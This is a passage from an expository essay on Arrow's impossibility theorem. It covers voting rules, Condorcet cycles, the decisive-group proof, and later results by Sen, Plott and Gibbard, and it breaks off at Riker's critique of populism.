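# Arrow's impossibility theorem, its practical force, and escapes by lottery and sortition

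## Rankings, majority votes and the search for a collective ordering

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions from their members' views. The American economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1950 in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* and expanded on it in a 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*. The theorem applies when each member of a group ranks three or more options from best to worst. Arrow showed that no fixed rule can turn every possible combination of these rankings into a consistent group ranking while also respecting unanimity, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and not letting one member's ranking always decide the group's. Economists and philosophers still disagree about how much this matters for real decisions. Some have proposed ways around it that use a lottery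 to choose either the winning option or the people who will decide.

### Rankings, profiles and rules

An option is anything a group might choose, such as a candidate, a tax rate or a site for a hospital. Arrow called options "alternatives" and had in mind whole states of society, described down to the goods each person holds, the work each person does and the statues the community puts up to famous men.

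A person's ranking must compare every pair of options, so that for any x and y the person prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent between them. It must also be consistent across pairs, so someone who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, must like x at least as much as z. Because ties are allowed, three options can be ranked in 13 ways: six without ties, six with a tie between two options, and one with all three tied.

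A profile is a list giving every person's ranking. Three people ranking three options can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 different profiles. A social welfare function is a rule that assigns one collective ordering to each profile. A collective ordering is a ranking for the whole group and, like a person's ranking, it must compare every pair of options and contain no cycle. In symbols, f(R₁, …, Rₙ) = R, where f is the social welfare function, R₁, …, Rₙ are the rankings of n people, and R is the group's ranking. Arrow took the name "social welfare function" from the economist Abram Bergson, who had used it for a formula that scores states of society.

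A social choice function assigns to each profile only a winner, or a set of winners if there is a tie. A collective ordering gives the winner as its top option, and also determines which option replaces it if it drops out. Arrow asked for an ordering for this reason. He pictured a community that chooses repeatedly, from lists that don't always include every option, and that settles its order of preference once and then takes the highest option available each time.

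Both kinds of function cover all the profiles that might arise, not just the one that does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that people look for a procedure before they know what anyone's preferences will be, so the procedure has to work for any profile.

### Four ways of counting

Plurality rule is the simplest and most common of the four voting rules that come up repeatedly in the literature on the theorem. The option with the most first places wins, and lower places don't count. This rule can pick an option that most voters like least. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, 34% of voters rank x, y, z, 33% rank y, z, x, and 33% rank z, y, x. Plurality rule elects x, although 66% of voters rank it last.

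In instant-runoff voting, each voter ranks all the options. An option with more than half of the first-place votes wins. If there is none, the counters eliminate the option with the fewest first-place votes, transfer each of its ballots to the next surviving option on that ballot, and count again, repeating this until one option has a majority. The OpenStax textbook *Contemporary Mathematics* describes the method as a simulated series of runoff elections, without the cost of bringing voters back to the polls. Alaska and Maine use it in some elections, as Stairs notes in *What Counts as the Best Way to Count Votes?* (2024).

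The Borda count gives each option points for its position on each ballot and ranks the options by total points. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Some writers award 3, 2 and 1 instead, which adds the same amount to every total and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the example above, for every 100 voters, y gets 133 points, z gets 99, and x, the plurality winner, comes last with 68.

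Pairwise majority voting compares the options two at a time. The group prefers x to y if more voters rank x above y than y above x, and the difference between the two counts is the majority margin of x over y. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option. In the same example, y is the Condorcet winner because it beats x by 66 to 34 and z by 67 to 33.

These rules can elect different candidates from the same ballots. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* applies five counting methods, including the Borda count and the search for a Condorcet winner, to an election with 55 voters and five candidates, and each method elects a different candidate.

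### A cycle of majorities

Pairwise majority voting is appealing because it settles each comparison in favor of the option more voters prefer. But suppose 100 voters rank three options, A, B and C, as follows:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | B | C |
| 30 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

The first and third groups prefer A to B, so A beats B by 70 votes to 30. The first and second groups prefer B to C, so B beats C by 75 to 25. A consistent person who preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C. But the second and third groups prefer C to A, so C beats A by 55 to 45. These results form a majority cycle, with margins of 40, 50 and 10. There is no Condorcet winner, because whichever option the group adopts, a majority prefers another.

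Each of the 100 voters in the example has a consistent ranking. The collective result is inconsistent because a different majority decides each of the three contests, and no voter belongs to all three majorities. The 45 voters in the largest group are on the winning side for A over B and for B over C, but on the losing side for C over A. Each of the other groups also wins two contests and loses one. Majority voting therefore does not guarantee that the three results will form a consistent ranking, even when every voter has one.

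The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, published this discovery in 1785, and it is now called Condorcet's paradox, or the paradox of voting. Arrow's 1950 paper opens with the smallest version, in which three people rank three policies, such as disarmament, cold war and hot war. Arrow also thought the pattern had appeared in the United States Congress, which had been considering three positions on federal money for education: no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools. Legislatures usually decide among such proposals by successive pairwise votes, so when there is a cycle, the order of the votes determines the result. In the example with 100 voters, the option that enters last always wins. A committee that first votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C will choose C. If it starts with B against C it will choose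 A, and if it starts with C against A it will choose B.

A cycle needs at least three options. In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that with only two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. It accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, and treats both options alike. If a voter shifts toward one option, the change breaks a tie in that option's favor and never counts against it.

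### From "which rule?" to "which properties?"

Condorcet's chief opponent on voting was his compatriot Jean-Charles de Borda, who in 1781 had proposed the points system now named after him. Both men asked who ought to win, given what the voters think of all the candidates. Neither answer was wholly new, since Ramon Llull had proposed pairwise majority voting in the Middle Ages and Nicolas Cusanus had proposed a variant of the Borda count. The eighteenth-century writers added a mathematical treatment and, according to Sen (1999) in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, a wish to keep both instability and arbitrariness out of collective decisions.

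Condorcet's and Borda's methods can pick different winners. Suppose 60 of 100 voters rank X, Y, Z and the other 40 rank Y, Z, X. A follower of Condorcet would elect X, which beats each of the others by 60 to 40. A follower of Borda would elect Y, which has 140 points to X's 120, because every voter places Y first or second while 40 voters place X last. Both have a sensible reason for their choice, and the dispute has never quite ended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reports, based on the main results in the field, that no single method is best in all situations.

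For a century and a half, most work on the subject continued to examine how particular procedures behaved. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, did this in the nineteenth century, and the Scottish economist Duncan Black did so in the 1940s.

Arrow set out to show that the difficulty was general, partly because he had seen that two methods, one from politics and one from economics, could fail to give a consistent order. The first was majority voting, which can produce cycles. The second was Nicholas Kaldor's compensation principle, a test that economists used for judging policies. Under that test, state x is better than state y if, starting from x, some scheme of payments could make everybody better off than they are in y, whether or not anyone actually makes the payments. Tibor Scitovszky had shown that the test can rank x above y and also y above x.

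To do that, Arrow could not examine rules one at a time. For three people and three options, a social welfare function assigns one of 13 collective orderings to each of 2,197 profiles, so there are 13 to the power 2,197 possible functions, a number with 2,448 digits. Arrow instead started from properties that a reasonable rule ought to have and asked which rules have them all. A proof of this kind covers even rules that nobody has thought of yet. He found that no rule has all the properties he chose, so a more ingenious voting system will not help, and the argument has to move to the properties themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this method has had more influence than the theorem. May's result on majority rule, two years later, is an early product of it.

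### Why only rankings

People in Arrow's framework submit only a ranking, so they cannot report that they care a great deal about one comparison and hardly at all about another. Voting theorists since Borda and Condorcet had worked mostly from rankings, but for an economist in 1950, using only rankings was a choice with a history.

An older school of welfare economics, descending from Jeremy Bentham, judged policies by adding up the utility, or satisfaction, that each person gets from them. This requires a common unit, so that one person's gain can offset another's loss. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins persuaded much of the profession that no such unit exists. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", he wrote, in a line that Sen quotes. Economists then tried to work with only each person's own ordering of the possibilities and the criterion that a change is an improvement if it makes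 everyone better off. This criterion doesn't help when people's interests conflict. Arrow gives the example of abolishing an excise tax. Together with a suitable redistribution of income, this could leave everybody better off, but a great many redistributions would do that, some better for one person and some for another, and the criterion provides no way to choose among them.

Settling such conflicts required a further criterion, which could now be based only on rankings. Sen points out that this returned welfare economics to the position of Borda and Condorcet, since personal rankings with no comparison between persons are analytically much the same as ballots. One theorem could therefore apply to both elections and economic policy.

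Arrow shared Robbins's view, and held in his book "that interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, even if an instrument could record exactly how strongly each person feels, a rule could not properly use the readings, because there is no fact about how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another person's opposite preference. Rankings avoid this problem. They also have the practical merit of being recoverable from behaviour, since someone who knows what a person would choose from every pair of options knows that person's whole ranking.

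Arrow's rankings leave out the strength of people's preferences, but they can reflect more than self-interest. Arrow let people rank states of society by any standard they liked, so one person might consider only his income relative to his neighbours' and another how equally society shares its wealth. He did not exclude any reason for a preference, arguing that to do so would itself be a value judgement. A man's dislike of factory smoke over his land therefore enters his ranking in the same way as his distaste for the religion of people on another continent.

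Sen and others later rejected the restriction to rankings, especially for judgements about social welfare rather than elections. In the example with 100 voters, the 45 who rank A, B, C may think B almost as good as A or almost as bad as C. Because they can submit only rankings, their ballots are the same in either case, and a social welfare function must return the same collective ordering.

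## What Arrow's theorem says and why it is true

Arrow's theorem rests on five conditions. Each looks modest, and several familiar rules meet four of them. Arrow regarded the conditions as value judgements about how a group should decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that in some settings a rule need not satisfy them all. The versions below are now standard and are based on his restatement in the 1963 edition of his book.

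### The five conditions

Let X be the set of options, and number the people from 1 to n. The notation xRᵢy means that person i likes x at least as much as y, and xPᵢy means that person i strictly prefers x to y, so that xRᵢy holds and yRᵢx does not. Without a subscript, R is the ranking that the rule f gives the group, and xPy means that R places x strictly above y. The options and the people stay fixed, and only the preferences vary.

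Unrestricted domain means that f gives a result for every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of n rankings of X. The condition is about variety in people's preferences, not in the options, so even a rule for choosing between two candidates can satisfy it.

Collective ordering requires R to be complete (for all x and y, xRy or yRx or both) and transitive (xRy and yRz imply xRz) at every profile. Arrow made this part of the definition of a social welfare function. Stating it as a separate condition makes it clear where the proof uses it, and lets the word "rule" also cover methods that sometimes violate it, such as pairwise majority voting. Theorists dispute whether a group needs an ordering.

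The Pareto condition is that if xPᵢy for every person i, then xPy. It applies only when everyone's preference is strict, so if 99 people prefer x to y and the hundredth is indifferent, it does not determine how the group ranks x and y. Arrow thought the only ground for objecting to the condition was "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want".

Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short, requires that the group's ranking of any two alternatives x and y depend only on how each person ranks x and y. Let R be the group's ranking at the profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) and R′ its ranking at (R′₁, …, R′ₙ). Suppose that for every i, xRᵢy if and only if xR′ᵢy, and yRᵢx if and only if yR′ᵢx. Then xRy if and only if xR′y, and yRx if and only if yR′x.

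The Borda count fails this condition. The first profile below is the earlier example of a majority cycle. In the second, adapted from a three-voter case in the Stanford Encyclopedia, B's position changes on every ballot, but each voter's order of A and C stays the same.

| Voters | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| 30 | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| 25 | C, A, B | B, C, A |

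In both profiles the same 45 voters prefer A to C and the same 55 prefer C to A. The Borda count gives A 115 points and C 80 in the first profile, but A 75 and C 85 in the second, so the group's ranking of A and C reverses although no voter's does. Pairwise majority voting puts C above A by 55 to 45 both times. The most contested question about Arrow's conditions is whether a rule should ignore the position of B.

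Some writers state independence with only the first half of the "if and only if" test, comparing xRᵢy with xR′ᵢy but not yRᵢx with yR′ᵢx. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this condition is more demanding. Suppose a town wants to adopt a reform if everyone strictly prefers it to the status quo, and to keep the status quo if everyone is indifferent. In both cases everyone likes the reform at least as much as the status quo, so under the shortened test the two profiles count as the same and the town cannot treat them differently. Arrow's condition permits the town's policy because it includes the reverse comparison, which distinguishes the two profiles.

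The fifth condition is that there is no dictator. Person k is a dictator if, for all x and y and at every profile, xPₖy implies xPy. This condition is much weaker than requiring that voters be treated equally. A company that gives one shareholder 49% of the votes and divides the rest among many others has no dictator, because the others can outvote that shareholder.

### The theorem

If there are at least three options and finitely many people, no social welfare function meets all five conditions. Any rule that meets unrestricted domain, collective ordering, Pareto and independence therefore has a dictator.

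Livson and Prokopenko (2025) restate the theorem in terms of cycles in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*. They prove that if a rule has an unrestricted domain, meets Pareto and independence, and has no dictator, then its result contains a cycle at some profile. They also prove that at some profile the cycle runs through every option. This is a stronger result because no option can then be ranked first, while a cycle among three options could still leave a fourth that beats them all.

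None of the five conditions is redundant, since dropping any one of them lets some rule through:

- Without collective ordering, pairwise majority voting meets the rest.
- Without independence, the Borda count does.
- Without the ban on dictators, a rule that copies one person's ranking does.
- Without Pareto, a rule that declares all the options tied, whatever people prefer, does.
- Without unrestricted domain, pairwise majority voting works again, provided the profiles that can arise never produce a cycle.

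The number of options matters too, because with only two, majority voting meets all five conditions.

The theorem also assumes that f is a function, so the same profile always yields the same ranking. A committee that settles close contests by tossing a coin could get different rankings from identical ballots, so its procedure is not a social welfare function. Rules that use chance need a separate analysis.

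A dictator in Arrow's sense settles only the comparisons on which he or she has a strict preference. Arrow supposed that an indifferent dictator would leave the choice to some or all of the others. Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, illustrate this with a company that ranks four options. The chief executive's strict preferences always prevail. If she is indifferent between x and y, a junior executive decides, and if he is also indifferent, x ranks above y. If she is indifferent between z and w, the other employees take a majority vote. This arrangement can satisfy every condition except the ban on dictators. But the company could not assign the pairs (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z) to three different people, because their separate decisions might form a cycle. A rule with a dictator is therefore guaranteed to meet the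 other four conditions only when individual rankings contain no ties.

### The proof by decisive groups

Suppose that f satisfies unrestricted domain, collective ordering, Pareto and independence. We prove that there is a dictator by considering groups whose shared preferences always become the collective preference.

A group G is decisive over the pair (x, y) if the collective ordering places x above y whenever all members of G strictly prefer x to y, whatever everyone else prefers. The order of the pair matters, since a group might be decisive over (x, y) but not over (y, x). A group that is decisive over every ordered pair is called decisive. By the Pareto condition, the whole population is decisive. A dictator is a decisive group with one member. The proof starts with the whole population and must show that some single person is also decisive.

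**From one pair to every pair.** Suppose there is a profile at which every member of G strictly prefers x to y, everyone else strictly prefers y to x, and society's ranking places x above y. Then G is decisive over every pair.

To see why, take any third option z and any profile in which everyone in G prefers x to z. The others may rank x and z in any order. Now form a second profile by moving y while keeping each person's order of x and z unchanged. Members of G place y between x and z, and everyone else places y above both. Unrestricted domain ensures that f has a result for this profile.

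In the second profile, all of G prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x, exactly as when G won. By independence, the group again places x above y. Everyone prefers y to z, so by Pareto the group places y above z. By collective ordering, the group therefore places x above z. Everyone orders x and z the same way in the two profiles, so by independence the group also places x above z in the first profile. Since the first profile could have been any in which G's members prefer x to z, G is decisive over (x, z).

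A mirror-image argument replaces the first option in the pair. Members of G rank z above x and x above y, and everyone else ranks x below both y and z. Pareto gives z above x, G's earlier win gives x above y, and collective ordering then gives z above y. Independence extends the result to every profile in which G's members prefer z to y, so G is decisive over (z, y).

Each move replaces one option in a pair with an option outside the pair. With three options, the moves can go from (x, y) to (x, z), (y, z), (y, x), (z, x), (z, y) and back to (x, y), covering all six ordered pairs. With more options, the same moves reach every pair. The theorem needs at least three options because with only two there is no outside option to swap in.

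A group that is decisive over just one pair satisfies the starting assumption, because unrestricted domain guarantees a profile in which everyone else opposes the group on that pair. The group is therefore decisive over every pair. Grossi (2021) calls this the contagion lemma in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*.

If we split a decisive group of at least two members into two parts, one of the parts must be decisive by itself.

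The first profile in the table above shows how. Suppose the 45 voters who rank A, B, C and the 30 who rank B, C, A together form a decisive group of 75. The other 25 rank C, A, B. Because the domain is unrestricted, f must rank the options at this profile. All 75 prefer B to C, so the group ranking places B above C. Collective ordering leaves two possibilities for A and C.

If A is above C, the 45 have won against full opposition, because they alone prefer A to C and the other 55 voters prefer C to A. By the previous step, the 45 are decisive. If A is not above C, then C is at least as high as A by completeness. Since B is above C, B is above A by transitivity. Only the 30 prefer B to A, and the other 70 prefer A to B, so the 30 have won against full opposition and are decisive.

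This argument doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. We can split any decisive group into two parts and apply the same reasoning when one part ranks the options A, B, C, the other ranks them B, C, A, and everyone else ranks them C, A, B.

Pareto makes the whole population decisive. When a decisive group is split in two, one of the parts is also decisive, so we can keep splitting the decisive part. At the first split nobody is outside the group, so nobody has the ranking C, A, B, but the argument still works. Each round leaves a smaller decisive group, and because the population is finite, the process ends with one person. If each split is as even as possible, 100 people need at most seven rounds. The last person is decisive over every pair and is therefore a dictator. The fifth condition forbids a dictator, which completes the proof.

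Theorists often call the two main steps field expansion and group contraction. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) uses these names in its short version of the proof.

### Why the proof needs a cycle

Condorcet's profile is the one that splits a decisive group. Under pairwise majority voting, neither the 45 nor the 30 ever win alone, so the result is the cycle described earlier. Once the group has placed B above C, a consistent ranking must put A above C against the wishes of 55 voters or B above A against the wishes of 70.

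Under Arrow's conditions, the overlap of two decisive groups is always decisive. Suppose the 70 voters who prefer A to B are decisive, and so are the 75 who prefer B to C. The collective ordering then puts A above C. But the only voters who want A above C are the 45 who belong to both groups, so by the first step of the proof those 45 are decisive too. Majorities don't work this way, because the overlap of two majorities can be a minority.

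The splitting step depends on the cyclic profile, so a rule may escape the theorem if that profile can never arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a committee of three in which, at every profile that can occur, at least two members have the same strict ranking. Pairwise majority voting returns that shared ranking, so it never produces a cycle, and it meets Pareto and independence as it always does. If each member also disagrees with both of the others in some profile, nobody is a dictator, and unrestricted domain is the only one of Arrow's conditions that fails.

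Ruling out some profiles is not enough if cyclic ones remain. Arrow observed that if people care only about their own share of goods, a rule need not cover cases in which someone prefers to have less. But suppose three such people divide a pie cut into six slices. Division A gives them 3, 1 and 2 slices respectively, B gives 2, 3 and 1, and C gives 1, 2 and 3. The first person ranks the divisions A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B, so majority voting still produces a cycle.

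With just two people, ties can prevent majority voting from producing a consistent ranking, just as a cycle can. If one person ranks the options A, B, C and the other ranks them B, C, A, majority voting ties A with B and A with C, yet both people prefer B to C. A consistent ranking with those two ties would have to tie B with C as well.

### Zelig, the dictator who follows

The committee on which two members always agree also shows that, when the domain is narrow, a dictator in Arrow's sense may have no influence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, one of the three members is Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. The committee decides by pairwise majority voting. Whenever Zelig strictly prefers x to y, his neighbour does too, and their two votes out of three carry the decision. His strict preferences therefore become the group's at every profile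 that can occur, which makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition even though he only copies his neighbour and influences no one.

The definition of a dictator requires only that one person's strict preferences match the group's, not that the person caused the match or has any power. The economist Aanund Hylland pointed out that if a rule covers only a single profile, a "dictator" may be someone who happened to be on the winning side of every question.

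The word "dictator" fits better when the domain is unrestricted, because the profiles then include many in which the dictator prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x, and the dictator prevails in all of them. The theorem gives no reason to think that existing elections have a dictator. Plurality rule and the Borda count have none, which is consistent with the theorem because they violate independence.

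### Dropping Pareto, and adding infinitely many people

Much of Arrow's result survives without the Pareto condition. In 1972 the economist Robert Wilson replaced it with a much weaker requirement, that the rule never fix one option strictly above another regardless of people's preferences. As Mossel and Tamuz present his result, a rule that meets this requirement along with unrestricted domain, collective ordering and independence must be one of two kinds. Either it always declares every option tied, or there is one person whose strict preferences it always follows or always reverses. Wilson then dropped the weaker requirement too, which allows the rule to fix some comparisons in advance, as a religious code might. Within any set of three or more options whose comparisons it leaves open, the same two possibilities remain.

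The proof depends on the population being finite, since splitting an infinite group need never end with one person. In 1970 Peter Fishburn showed that with infinitely many people, some rule meets all five conditions. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, explains this through a result of Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann. Under Arrow's other conditions, the decisive groups form an ultrafilter. This means that exactly one of every group and its complement is decisive, any group that includes a decisive group is decisive, and the overlap of two decisive groups is decisive. In a finite population all the decisive groups share one person, the dictator, but in an infinite population they may have no member in common. Some theorists then speak of an "invisible dictator", an idea that *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (2016)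 takes up. The decisive groups close in on a point that mathematicians add to the set of voters, rather than on an actual voter. Real electorates are finite, so this offers no practical escape. Even with infinitely many voters, the result gives no procedure for running such a vote, because the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice are not enough to prove that these ultrafilters exist.

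### Common misreadings

Arrow's theorem is about what a rule can do with a given set of rankings, so the conflict would remain even if every voter were honest. It is often mistaken for a theorem about strategic voting, in which people misreport their preferences to get a better result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, strategic voting played no part in Arrow's presentation, and theorists took it up seriously only later. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a separate theorem about strategic voting in the 1970s.

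People also confuse monotonicity with Arrow's conditions. A rule is monotonic if a winning option never loses because some voters move it higher on their ballots. Some rules that hold a runoff between the two leading candidates are not monotonic. In a 25-voter example from Grossi, c wins the runoff against a by 17 votes to 8. If two voters then raise c on their ballots, a drops out in the first round instead of b, and c loses the runoff to b by 13 to 12. Arrow's original list included a condition of this kind, but he needed it only to derive Pareto, which the later version assumes directly. The proof above never uses monotonicity, so giving it up would not make Arrow's conditions compatible.

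The theorem establishes only that each rule breaks at least one condition somewhere among all the possible profiles, so a particular election can still go well. In the earlier example comparing Condorcet's method with Borda's, pairwise majority voting gives the consistent ranking X, Y, Z. A failure of independence does not show up in a single election, because it consists in treating two profiles differently. Arrow later remarked that most systems will not work badly all the time, and that he had proved only that all can work badly at times.

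Mossel and Tamuz report that, for rankings without ties, a rule that meets independence and gives a consistent ranking at a high enough proportion of all profiles must agree with a dictatorial rule at a large proportion of them. This limits how much say a rule can give every voter if it meets independence and produces cycles only at a tiny fraction of profiles. These proportions count all possible profiles equally, however unlikely some of them may be. In an actual electorate, where many voters may share similar rankings, majority voting could produce cycles far less often than it does across all possible profiles.

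## Whether a group needs a complete and consistent ranking

Pairwise majority voting violates only one of Arrow's five conditions, collective ordering. If a group does not need an ordering, the theorem does not rule out majority voting, and the group can accept the cycles it produces. Arrow first defended the ordering condition by analogy with a single person. He wrote in 1950 that a community that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C "if the community is to be regarded as behaving rationally".

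### Buchanan's objection

The American economist James Buchanan attacked the analogy in 1954. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A seems confused because one mind holds all three preferences, but in the example with 100 voters nobody holds all three. Calling the result irrational treats the community as one more person with preferences of its own, and Buchanan denied that such a person exists. He wrote that voting and the market rest on a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx, *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), he and Gordon Tullock declined to discuss social rationality at all and started from the presumption "that only the individual chooses" (see the chapter *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, on Econlib).

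Buchanan even saw merit in cycles. Econlib (2013) quotes him asking whether "a guaranteed rotation of outcomes" would not be preferable, since it lets the minority of one round join the majority in a later one. Suppose the 100 voters vote every year and adopt whichever option beats the one in force. C replaces A, B replaces C, and then A replaces B. Every three years, each voter gets her first choice for one year, her second for one and her last for one. If 55 of them had ranked A first, A would have stayed in force permanently and the other 45 would never have had their first choice.

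This defence suits a tax rate, which a community can change cheaply, better than the site of a hospital. After three changes the community is back at A and has paid for all three. Economists call the same problem in individuals the money pump. Someone with cyclic preferences pays a little for each swap and ends up with what he had at the start. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) cites Peter Fishburn's reply that the argument begs the question, because it measures the loss in money, over which everyone's preferences are transitive.

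A cycle in preferences also does not guarantee that the group will rotate among the options. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, distinguishes a static cycle, which is a pattern in people's preferences, from a dynamic one, in which the group actually moves from option to option and back. If nobody calls another vote, the last winner stays in force, even though a majority would prefer another option.

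Some economists of the Austrian school, which favours free markets, have used Buchanan's critique to argue that Arrow's theorem counts against voting and planning but not markets. Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, finds the critique faulty and sees no compelling case for exempting markets. Still, Buchanan had a point that anyone who requires a group's preferences to be transitive needs a reason beyond the fact that a sensible person's preferences are.

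### The order of the votes

Arrow offered another reason in the 1963 edition of his book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that transitivity makes a group's choice independent of the path taken to reach it, but he did not develop the idea.

The argument does not assume that a group has a mind. In the committee described earlier, the option that enters the voting last wins, so a chairman who wants B can get it by putting A against C first. He then decides the outcome with at most one vote of his own. Someone who thinks that only individuals matter has as much reason as anyone else to object to one person having this power over others.

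With a fourth option, the chairman can do worse. Suppose D resembles B but is slightly inferior in everybody's eyes, so that every voter ranks it just below B:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 | A, B, D, C |
| 30 | B, D, C, A |
| 25 | C, A, B, D |

The committee first votes between A and B, and A wins by 70 to 30. C then beats A by 55 to 45, and D beats C by 75 to 25. The committee adopts D, although all 100 members prefer B to D. B lost in the first round, so the committee never voted between B and D.

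Members who look ahead can prevent this. The 25 who rank C first can see that a vote for C in the second round leads to D, which they like least. If they vote for A instead, A beats C and then beats D by 70 to 30. But they can do this only if they know the agenda and the other members' preferences.

### A weaker kind of consistency

In 1973 the economist Charles Plott worked out what Arrow's second argument requires. Suppose a group divides its options into smaller sets, chooses the best from each, and then chooses again among those. Plott called a method of choice path independent if the final result is the same however the group divides the options. In symbols, C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)), where C(S) is the set of options the group chooses from S.

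Majority voting fails this test in the original example with three options. From the sets {A, B} and {B, C}, the group chooses A and B respectively, and then chooses A over B. From {A, C} and {B, C}, it chooses C and B, and then B over C.

An ordering would pass the test, but Plott found that a group's preferences also pass if its strict preferences are transitive, even if its ties are not. Economists call such preferences quasi-transitive, and individuals often have them. Someone may be unable to taste the difference between one spoonful of sugar in coffee and one and a half, or between one and a half and two, and still clearly prefer one to two. So Arrow's reply to Buchanan supports a weaker condition than the one his theorem uses.

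The difference matters, because Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that quasi-transitivity is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions. He used a rule under which the group places x above y if at least one person prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x. If neither option ranks above the other by this test, they tie. The rule covers all profiles, respects unanimity, compares two options without regard to any others, and has no dictator.

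In the example with D, Sen's rule yields one strict preference, for B over D. The group is indifferent between B and A and between A and D, so its indifference is not transitive. The best options are A, B and C, and the group ends up with those three however the four are divided up, so no agenda can lead it to D. But the rule does not help the group choose among A, B and C, which is what the members disagree about.

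### Gibbard's oligarchs

Sen himself noted that people would not generally find the rule attractive. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that every other rule of this kind has a similar defect. He published the proof in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard 2014), in response to Frederic Schick's proposal to give up the transitivity of ties. Any rule that produces quasi-transitive preferences and meets Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain, Pareto and independence is what Gibbard calls a liberum veto oligarchy, after the right of any deputy in the old Polish parliament to stop a measure. Under such a rule, the group strictly prefers x to y whenever every member of a fixed set of people, the oligarchs, does, and it cannot place x above y if even one oligarch strictly prefers y to x.

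A short proof uses the decisive groups from the proof of Arrow's theorem. Two of the earlier steps rely only on strict preferences, so they still hold: a group that wins on one pair against full opposition is decisive over every pair, and the overlap of two decisive groups is decisive. Splitting a decisive group no longer works. In the profile where 45 members of a decisive group rank A, B, C and the other 30 rank B, C, A, the collective preference still puts B above C. But A can now tie with both B and C, and then neither part of the group has won a pair on its own.

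Let G be the smallest decisive group, and assume that no individual ranking contains ties. Suppose that some member of G prefers x to y but the collective preference places y above x. The people who prefer y to x have then prevailed although everyone else preferred x to y, so they are decisive, and so is their overlap with G. But the overlap excludes the member who prefers x to y, so it is smaller than G, which is impossible because G is the smallest decisive group. Every member of G therefore has a veto.

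Under Sen's rule everyone is an oligarch, and ties are very common. Three people who rank three options without ties can produce 216 profiles. In 102 of them, Sen's rule leaves all three options tied. It produces a ranking with no ties in only six, those in which all three people rank the options the same way.

In larger groups, even near-agreement often produces a tie. Suppose that each of 100 people has a 99% chance of preferring x to y, independently of the others. All 100 prefer x only about 37% of the time, and otherwise the options tie. With 1,000 such people, the group prefers x to y only about once in 23,000 cases. The group still has to do something when options tie, and in practice it will often keep the existing policy, so each person's veto protects the status quo.

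A smaller oligarchy produces fewer ties, but the people outside it have no influence except when some oligarch is indifferent. An oligarchy of one is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense. Under Gibbard's theorem, a group must therefore either give power to a few people or hardly ever reach a decision.

### Asking only that there be no cycle

A group could replace path independence with the weaker requirement that its strict preferences never form a cycle. With finitely many options, this ensures that at least one is unbeaten.

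A high majority threshold achieves this without giving anyone a veto. Suppose the group ranks one option above another only if at least 67 of the 100 voters prefer it. In the original three-option example, A ranks above B with 70 votes and B ranks above C with 75, but A and C tie because only 55 voters prefer C to A. A is the only unbeaten option. The order of the votes matters again, though. If the group compares A with B first and then the winner with C, A and C tie, because B has been eliminated and can no longer defeat C.

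The threshold must also rise with the number of options. A cycle of k options has k links, and a voter with a consistent ranking can support at most k − 1 of them. To exclude cycles, the threshold must therefore exceed (k − 1)/k of the votes. With 100 voters, that means 67 votes for three options, 91 for ten, and all 100 for a hundred, which again gives everyone a veto. Ingham describes the same limit by noting that when there are at least as many options as people, every option can have an alternative that all but one of the people prefer.

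Brandl and Brandt survey half a century of attempts to weaken transitivity. They quote Sen, who wrote in 1995 that the arbitrary power of Arrow's dictator "lingers in one form or another even when transitivity is dropped", as long as some regularity, such as the absence of cycles, remains. In their own solution, the group chooses among lotteries over the options, where a best choice can exist without transitivity.

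### Riker on the will of the people

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker argued against populism as a view of democracy. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, he defined populism as the belief that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that the people are free when their wishes are law.

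He started from the fact that reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Even someone who knew every voter's preferences could not say what "the people" had chosen without knowing how officials would count the votes.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all the conditions, and Riker saw no way to single out one of the imperfect rules as the best, and so as the one that reveals the people's will.

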